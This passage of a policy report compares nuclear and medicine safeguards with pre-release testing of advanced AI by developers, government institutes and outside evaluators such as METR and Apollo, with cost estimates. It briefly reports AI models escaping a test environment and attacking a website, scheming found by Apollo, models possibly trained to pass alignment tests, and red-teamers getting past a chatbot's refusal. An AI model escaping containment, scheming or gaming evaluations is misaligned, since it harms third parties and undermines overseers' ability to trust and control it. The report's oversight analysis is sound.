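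The programme is also small, taking in 11 states in its first six years, and it depends on voluntary contributions. Eighteen countries and the European Commission support it. When the IAEA reported on the first year of the 2024–2026 cycle, nine countries had given money for that cycle, including Saudi Arabia, which had received help in the pilot. If donors lose interest, the IAEA will still inspect Cameroon's nuclear material, but it may not be able to finish helping Cameroon account for it.

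### Sharing an inspectorate

States can also pool part of the work with their neighbours. European states have done this since the late 1950s through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Operators of nuclear sites in the EU report to the European Commission, which keeps the nuclear material accounts, sends its own inspectors and passes the reports to the IAEA. Small EU members can rely on this common inspectorate for work they would struggle to staff alone.

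The IAEA still verifies the material and reaches its own conclusions, so the two bodies partly duplicate each other's work. To limit this, they coordinate inspections and share tools. They jointly developed software to review data from monitoring equipment, and the IAEA authorised the software for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. They are also working with Finland's nuclear regulator on safeguards for the country's underground spent-fuel repository.

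Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, created a joint agency called ABACC in 1991. It maintains a common accounting system and sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each country thus gets experienced inspectors who have good reason to be thorough, because they are checking on their neighbour. The IAEA also carries out its own verification under an agreement with both countries and ABACC. ABACC has contributed a method, which bears its name, for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. The IAEA has been testing the method in the field in three states.

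Neither ABACC nor Euratom is evidence that states with very little capacity can build a regional inspectorate together. Brazil and Argentina both had substantial nuclear industries and trained specialists before they founded ABACC, and Euratom draws on some of the richest countries in the world. The African Commission on Nuclear Energy runs regional safeguards events, but it does not keep accounts and inspect sites for its members as Euratom does. Pooling also concentrates responsibility, so if Euratom's accounting system failed, the IAEA would have trouble with reports from every EU member at once.

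### Access and money

Safeguards inspectors can verify only what they have access to. The IAEA (2025) told its board that, after military attacks on Iran, it had withdrawn all its inspectors from the country by the end of June 2025 for safety reasons. In February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026), Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, quotes the agency as saying that it stopped verification under Iran's NPT agreement after 28 February.

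For 2025 the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, including the country's highly enriched uranium. Iran has plenty of nuclear specialists, so more training would not have solved the problem. The EU blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation and insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement. The IAEA can report a breach to its board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but its inspectors cannot force their way into a building.

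Ukraine cooperated, but the war kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The IAEA concluded that Ukraine's declared material had remained in peaceful use in 2025, but it could not draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country had. Cameras and unattended instruments help in such cases by recording activity at a site while inspectors are away, if they were installed beforehand and still have power.

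The IAEA also has more to inspect each year, because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep growing. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes this growing workload and the agency's strained budgets. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but it increasingly depends on donations to develop new methods and equipment. The document lists the 17 capabilities that most need outside support. One is strengthening national safeguards authorities, which therefore competes for donors' money with better cameras, laboratory instruments and satellite data.

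## Who can test advanced AI systems before release today?

The company that builds an advanced AI system does most of the testing before release. A few government institutes and private testers also examine unreleased models, nearly always because the developer lets them. Other institutes mostly study models that the public can already use, and most countries have no institute. No international body inspects advanced AI systems as the IAEA inspects nuclear material.

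### The developers

A developer can start testing long before anyone outside sees the model. It can examine the model's internal workings, run tests in its own data centres, and decide whether and when to release. It therefore has all six parts of review capacity, but it loses money if its testers find a reason to delay the release.

Test facilities can also fail. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that in 2026 OpenAI's new cybersecurity models escaped from a closed test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

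OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They agreed to bring in external auditors to check that their controls and monitoring work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

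### Britain's AI Security Institute

Among governments, Britain has the longest public record of testing unreleased models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the technology ministry, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four AISI experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax and, when it refused, used an algorithm of their own.

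The institute had begun pre-release testing by February 2024. Late that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would act against its users' or developers' intentions. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, though probably not all of them before release, since it also tests models after launch.

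Some of these tests led developers to change their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. The institute was the only non-American body with access to assess the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. CEPA describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's own summary is more restrained and reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

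No law requires developers to give the institute their models, and the institute cannot block a release. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. Bradley is not a neutral judge, but companies have kept supplying models voluntarily for more than two years, so they evidently benefit from doing so.

### The American centre and the NSA

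The US institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, NIST, has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, after a presidential order told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

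In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements. Meta was not among the five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

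The centre has much less money than its British counterpart. IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, and $850 million to match Britain's institute as a share of total government spending.

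Under IFP's cost model, $15 million would pay for roughly 33 people and $1 million of computing. The model uses a figure of $350,000 a year for each employee, plus 10 percent for overheads, then adds 10 percent of that total for contractors and 8 percent for computing. The centre may divide its money differently, and it can borrow experts from other agencies. Still, $1 million is a small computing budget for a body that tests cyber capabilities. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

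Since June 2026 the centre has shared the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

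Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, disputes that the framework is "voluntary". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies take part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the agency has seen, or whether a developer could refuse it without consequences.

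According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework does not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These include the leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The American centre also tests Chinese models, but usually after their release. It has evaluated several DeepSeek models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities with AISI.

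### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission, it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with developers about how they assess and limit risks.

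The office's capacity for testing is less clear. The European Commission has said the office employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a more useful figure, the 40 people who work on AI safety. The trade site Forkast later reported a total of about 165, which the Commission has not confirmed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, four times the number now working on safety.

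The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit were unfilled, although the office had recruited specialists from Google and AISI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* introduces an adviser, Professor Abate, who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. The Commission also buys outside expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

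The Commission has described its powers and its talks with developers in detail, but it has not described a pre-release test by its own staff comparable to AISI's. Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission. A right to demand access is more useful when the office has the staff to use it, and its first formal evaluations should show whether it does.

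### METR, Apollo Research and other private testers

Third-party evaluators, which are outside both the developer and government, tend to specialise. METR, in Berkeley, tests how far models can act and copy themselves without human help. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its users. Irregular, a security company, works on cyber capabilities and has published research on them with AISI.

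These organisations see unreleased models by agreement with the developer, which lets them advise the developer but gives them no power over its decisions. For example, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the system card that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version, inside or outside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

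### Institutes that mostly study released models

Several countries with AI institutes have published tests or guidance, but there is little evidence that these institutes regularly receive unreleased models from American developers.

Singapore has done the most testing in this group. Its institute has led international exercises on how models behave in different languages and how AI agents handle sensitive information. Japan's institute has concentrated on methods, and in 2024 it published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. South Korea's institute is part of a public research laboratory, and Seoul hosted a meeting of the international network of institutes in July 2026. Canada's institute has funded outside research and taken part in joint tests.

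Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, less than a quarter of what AISI receives in one year. Because Australia imports its leading models, it may be able to test them only after they have gone on sale worldwide, according to hey.paris, a personal blog that compares the institute with its British and American counterparts. The blog suggests that an Australian institute could test some things better than a foreign one, such as how well systems handle Indigenous names and regional accents.

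Kenya helped found the international network and took part in joint tests that included Kiswahili. India set up its institute in 2025 as a group of universities and other partners, and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026. CEPA lists Brazil among the countries that now have an institute. It is unclear how much independent testing these three countries do or how large their testing budgets are.

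China has considerable technical skill, spread across many organizations. Its counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of China's leading laboratories, published a risk analysis of Chinese and foreign models that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory tested models that were already available, so its analysis does not show whether Chinese institutes get access to leading Chinese models before release.

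All these institutes can do serious work more easily on open-weight models, because they don't have to ask the developer for access. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an institute with enough computing power can learn a lot about current risks from such models. But it can only test them this way after they are released, and people who have already downloaded a model can keep it whatever the tests find.

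Most states have no AI institute. Nine countries and the EU launched the international network, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Israel have since set up their own institutes, bringing the total to 14 countries. Counting all 27 EU members as served by the EU's AI Office raises the total to 39, which leaves 154 of the United Nations' 193 members without an institute. Some of these may have a university or security agency that can test released models, but they have no equivalent of an AI institute that other governments would recognise.

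### The international network and its joint tests

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. hey.paris presumes that the new name was meant to keep the Americans involved. That is a guess, although the US government had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

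Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise in November 2024, which used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in method, or in how a tester had optimised the model to run, could change the results. Two institutes could therefore report different scores for what they believed was the same test.

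Singapore led the second exercise, which the network described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied by language. A safety result in English may therefore be a poor guide to safety in Kiswahili, and a state that wants to check may need speakers of the language as well as a licence for the testing software.

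The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Together they tested a mix of open and closed models on public sets of tasks. Their main aim was to find out what goes wrong in testing agents, so the results are not a ranking of the models.

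These exercises spread testing methods more widely than access to unreleased models. The first two used models that were already available for download, and the third used tasks that anyone could obtain. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests. A new institute can therefore practise with the same tools as an experienced one without persuading a developer to share an unreleased model.

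Agreements between individual governments can go further. Britain and the United States signed one in April 2024 that covers joint testing and shared access to models. AISI's May 2026 agreement with Australia promises cooperation on good testing practice and an exchange of research findings, which is useful but does not amount to access. Even the British arrangement may be less secure than it looks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

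### Which laws require a review?

Most of the laws now in force require the developer to review its own model. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must evaluate those models, manage the risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The AI Office can test a model itself, but a developer can release a model without its approval. Forkast reported that the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 model providers in late August 2026 and had issued no fines by early September. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027.

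California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

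From 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any US state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But developers release new models every few months, so an auditor may first see a model long after its release unless the developer also arranges a review beforehand.

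South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, likewise requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks from those models. China has come closer to requiring permission for release. Since August 2023, companies offering public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of this review concerns forbidden content, including political speech, so passing it is weak evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

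### The actors compared

The table sets each actor against the six parts of review capacity. "Unclear" means that public information does not settle the matter.

| Actor | Mandate | Access | Skilled staff | Equipment | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Own policies; legal duties in some places | Complete, throughout development | Extensive; numbers mostly unclear | Own data centres | Set their own schedules | Can delay or cancel a release |
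| Britain's AISI | Government research body without legal power over developers | Unreleased models, by agreement | More than 100 technical staff | Priority use of national computing; £66 million a year in funding | Depends on the developer | Advice only |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Unclear; funding suggests a few dozen | Classified facilities; computing budget unclear | Unclear | Advice only |
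| NSA | Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary; participating companies unclear | Unclear | Classified; details unclear | Up to 30 days for covered models | Decides which models are covered; no formal power to block them |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Can demand it | About 40 people on safety | Unclear; some outside contractors | Unclear | Can require changes and impose fines |
| Institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | Mainly research and advice | Mostly released models; pre-release access unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Little limit for open-weight models | Mostly advice |
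| Institutes in Kenya, India and Brazil | Unclear | Released models; pre-release access unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Little limit for open-weight models | Unclear |
| Chinese authorities and laboratories | Registration law for public services | Services under review and released models; other access unclear | Strong laboratories; government numbers unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Regulator can withhold registration |
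| METR and Apollo Research | Agreement with the developer | Some unreleased models | Specialists; current numbers unclear | Partly dependent on developers | Often short | Advice only |
| States without an institute | Usually none specific to AI models | Released models | Few or none assigned | Little or none assigned | No chance to test before release | General law and decisions about their own purchases |

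## What stops other governments and outside testers from doing the same?

Britain's institute and a few private testers can examine unreleased models because developers give them access. Other governments and testers need the same access, as well as enough time, money, computing power and skilled people to use it. An experienced non-profit such as METR mostly lacks access and time, while a ministry in a poor country may have nobody who could run a test even if a developer offered it a model.

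### From a shared connection to the company's own records

Black-box access usually runs through an API, a connection to a model on the developer's computers. Before a release, testers often share a single connection with others, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The developer also caps the number of requests, so testers can't run large evaluations in the time they have.

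A more generous developer raises the cap or grants grey-box access, which gives testers a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access can include the full weights (the model's trained parameters), which testers can run and alter on their own machines. Developers of closed models have good reason not to share the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's restrictions.

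Even a tester with the model's weights needs documents and conversations to learn how the company's staff use the model and what has gone wrong internally. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it read unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and verbally. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a later assessment, from August to October 2026, in which METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and questioned researchers about them. But METR neither requested nor received access to try those models. A tester can therefore have extensive access to a company's internal information without any access to the models it describes.

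Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

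The timing of access also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. A tester who gets a model two weeks before its release may be examining one that the company's employees have used for months.

### Why testers try to stay on good terms with developers

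Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all result from this dependence. A developer can put pressure on testers without threatening them. If it has room for three, it can invite the three who caused it the least trouble last time, and the others will notice.

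In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator could meet both conditions and still have friends who work there.

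METR's record in 2026 suggests that dependence has not silenced it. It published severe criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic then widened METR's access. But outsiders cannot see which findings a tester has left out, and a less established organisation might not be invited back after similar criticism.

A government could avoid the problem by legally requiring developers to submit their models, but Dias doubts that many developing countries would dare. The EU's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies, provoked threats of tariffs, and most developing economies have too little leverage to withstand such pressure, particularly if they depend on foreign aid. Another obstacle is the American Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which bars companies from giving foreign authorities people's personal communications, even in anonymised form, unless there is a treaty or special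 agreement. An institute that wanted to study how people in its own country use a chatbot might therefore be unable to get the conversations from the developer.

### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios in 2026 that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The shorter time matters more when the developer also caps the number of requests, because testers then can't speed up the tests by adding money or staff.

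Suppose an institute has 200 tasks for AI agents and runs each one ten times, since an agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt. At 500 requests per run, those 2,000 runs take a million requests. The developer accepts 200 requests a minute and four testers share the connection equally, so the institute gets 50 a minute, or 72,000 a day, and needs about two weeks to finish. In five days it would complete about a third of the work, and it would have to choose which dangers to leave out before it knew anything about the model.

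Institutes can prepare much of the work in advance, but tests become less useful over time. Many leading models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, which makes it hard to tell how capable they are. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent, developers may be training their models on the benchmark. Cisco built a private benchmark for its own models. A new institute can download free testing software and public question sets, but some of those questions no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

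Harder tests can be very expensive to build. Somebody asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, to build a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities, known as zero-days. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying zero-days for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $500,000 to $1 million for ten, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. One leading AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead, which would make other people's systems part of the test.

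### What a full test campaign might cost

Dias cites an older kind of test whose costs have been published, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which ran 30 models through 42 scenarios to measure qualities such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. The test took about 17 million queries and 12 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers paid $38,001 for access to the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time on the open ones, the equivalent of running one chip for more than two years.

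HELM's queries averaged about 700 tokens. An agent that works on a difficult task for hours can use millions, because it repeatedly rereads its instructions, its earlier steps and the output of its tools. The budget below continues the example of the institute with 200 tasks. Every figure is an assumption, including the price of $5 per million tokens.

| Part of the campaign | Assumptions | Cost |
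|---|---|---|
| Routine agent tests | 2,000 runs of 5 million tokens | $50,000 |
| Long agent tests | The 30 hardest tasks, ten more attempts each, 100 million tokens per attempt | $150,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 specialists for 15 days at $1,000 a day | $150,000 |
| Human uplift study | 60 participants at $1,000 each | $60,000 |
| The institute's own staff | 10 people for 6 weeks at $4,000 a week | $240,000 |
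| Total | | $650,000 |

The routine agent tests of this one model use 10 billion tokens, nearly as many as HELM used for 30 models. There are far fewer long tests, but together they cost three times as much as the routine ones. An institute short of money would be tempted to cut the long tests first, even though they are the most likely to reveal what a persistent attacker could do.

The budget leaves out zero-days, secure buildings and the months spent designing the tests. Salaries and token prices vary, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as much. Dias puts India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million, which would pay for three such campaigns and almost nothing else. A developer could save the institute $200,000 by waiving its token charges, but the institute would then depend on the developer for money as well as access.

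A reviewer has to test the newest model, whatever it costs to run, so it can't count on the falling price of a given level of AI performance to make reviews cheaper. If a cheaper model matched today's results within a year at a tenth of the price, repeating the agent tests on it would cost $20,000 instead of $200,000, but that saving wouldn't apply to the newest model, for which the old tasks may also be too easy. METR (2026) gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

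If next year's tasks need five times as many tokens and the newest model costs the same per token as this year's, the agent tests will cost $1 million. Even if the price per token halves, they will cost $500,000. The specialists, participants and staff will cost as much as before. Falling prices do help an institute that wants to know whether a model is as dangerous as last year's best. That may be the more useful question for a state that mainly uses older, cheaper models.

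### Chips, staff and languages

For her study of testing in developing countries, Dias interviewed 20 people from civil society, universities and assurance firms who evaluate or audit AI in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. A sample this small can show what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common each one is.

Many of them named a lack of computing power as a major problem. All countries other than the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the world's GPU clusters, and testers can't necessarily use the chips in their own country. Renting GPUs from Google Cloud costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest. Dias describes remote access as often prohibitively expensive for academics and civil society groups.

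Skilled staff may be harder to get than chips, which can be rented by the month from another continent at short notice. In developing countries, training is expensive and scarce, and skilled people emigrate for better pay and prospects. Wealthy governments have trouble recruiting too, as Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office have found.

India's $2 million would pay for fewer than six people at the $350,000 a year that IFP assumed for each employee of the American centre. Indian salaries are lower, but an institute that pays them may train people who then leave for a company or a foreign institute. Reviewing one company closely can also take a whole team. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and an organisation that wanted as many inside each of five leading developers would need thirty for that work alone.

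Testing in local languages takes work that a foreign tester is unlikely to do. Fewer than 20 percent of the world's people speak English, the main language of AI testing, while Africa alone has an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 languages. Evaluators in India who adapted a standard bias test to include caste had to rewrite the questions, translate them with software, have human translators check the translations, and develop new measures of bias before they could begin their experiments.

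Translating a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions into seven languages, the number used in the Indian test, would produce 7,000 translations. At three minutes each, checking them would take one person 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. That person would have to read all seven languages, so in practice evaluators need several people. They may also have to repeat some of the work when they change a question. The work is slow but not especially technical, and it needs no secret information from the developer, so a country with little money may do better to start here than with tests for cyberattacks.

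Privacy rules can make local testing even more expensive. The Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, needed data from several countries to assess AI safety, but data protection laws and rules against moving data abroad obstructed this. It resorted to federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on local devices, and blockchain-based cryptography. Dias considers both extremely difficult to implement and thinks anonymising the data could have protected people equally well at a fraction of the cost. A government could remove this obstacle by changing its own rules.

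Some governments may not want to review AI before deployment. Dias reports that many policymakers in developing countries regard AI regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI, and that the poorest states understandably prioritize reducing hunger and violence. These countries also have few local developers to create demand for testing. One interviewee said that the companies there that have their AI assessed are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it because of foreign rules such as the EU's.

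### What METR could see, and what it concluded

METR has more experience with this work than most outside testers, so its 2026 reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how much a skilled reviewer's verdict depends on access.

In May METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were badly framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations. METR could find the faults in the argument by reading carefully, but it needed evidence from outside the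 report to decide whether the conclusion was true.

METR published its next assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its feedback.

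Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the low risk depends on limited capabilities, the verdict might not hold for the next model.

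The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled team at a foreign institute, working from the public report, would probably have rated the monitoring too highly, and more training would not have corrected the mistake.

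METR had still more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

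Other reviewers cannot build much on what METR learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The worry is reasonable, since a published account of how to speed up AI research could itself increase the danger. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes METR.

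Redactions don't always obscure this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

A deeper difficulty, which Cotra (2026) identifies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. If there were an accepted method, a company could publish a result without revealing its secrets, and a new institute could hire competent people and teach them the procedure. For now, outside reviewers have to rely on judgement, which takes longer to learn than a procedure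 and is harder for others to check.

### Models that anyone can download

Testers of an open-weight model don't need anyone's permission, so they don't have to worry about whether the developer will invite them back. They can run the model as often as their hardware allows, publish everything they find and let others repeat the tests.

Other governments and outside testers still need enough hardware to run an open model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which several institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A tester therefore needs at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the model at full precision. Compressing the parameters reduces the number of GPUs needed but may change the model's behaviour. According to Dias, the testing methods are largely the same as for closed models, so a tester also needs much the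 same staff.

Open weights also give testers more versions to consider. Anyone can train the model further, which can remove its refusals and, Dias warns, introduce harmful data or new kinds of failure. A test of the original model's safeguards may therefore be a poor guide to the version that a criminal or a local company is running. Reviewers can partly address this by first removing the refusals and then measuring what the model can do, but they cannot test every variant. Full campaigns on fifty variants, at $650,000 each, would cost $32.5 million.

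An institute could examine an open-weight model in time to stop its release only if the developer shared it beforehand, which would again depend on the developer's goodwill or on a law. This makes little difference to most states, because they have no say over the release of closed models either. After release, a small institute with three engineers and some rented chips could learn more about an open-weight model than about most closed ones, and could still advise its country's hospitals and banks on whether to use it.

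## Which lessons from weapons, medicines and nuclear material carry over to AI?

Zimbabwe's drug regulator can use WHO's review of a tablet because the tablet on sale is the same product that WHO examined. The IAEA can audit a country's plutonium because plutonium can be weighed. Both arrangements depend on properties of the product that AI systems may lack, even if the institutions reviewing them work well. The table compares advanced AI systems with the older products on six such properties.

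| Property | Weapons | Medicines | Nuclear material | Advanced AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
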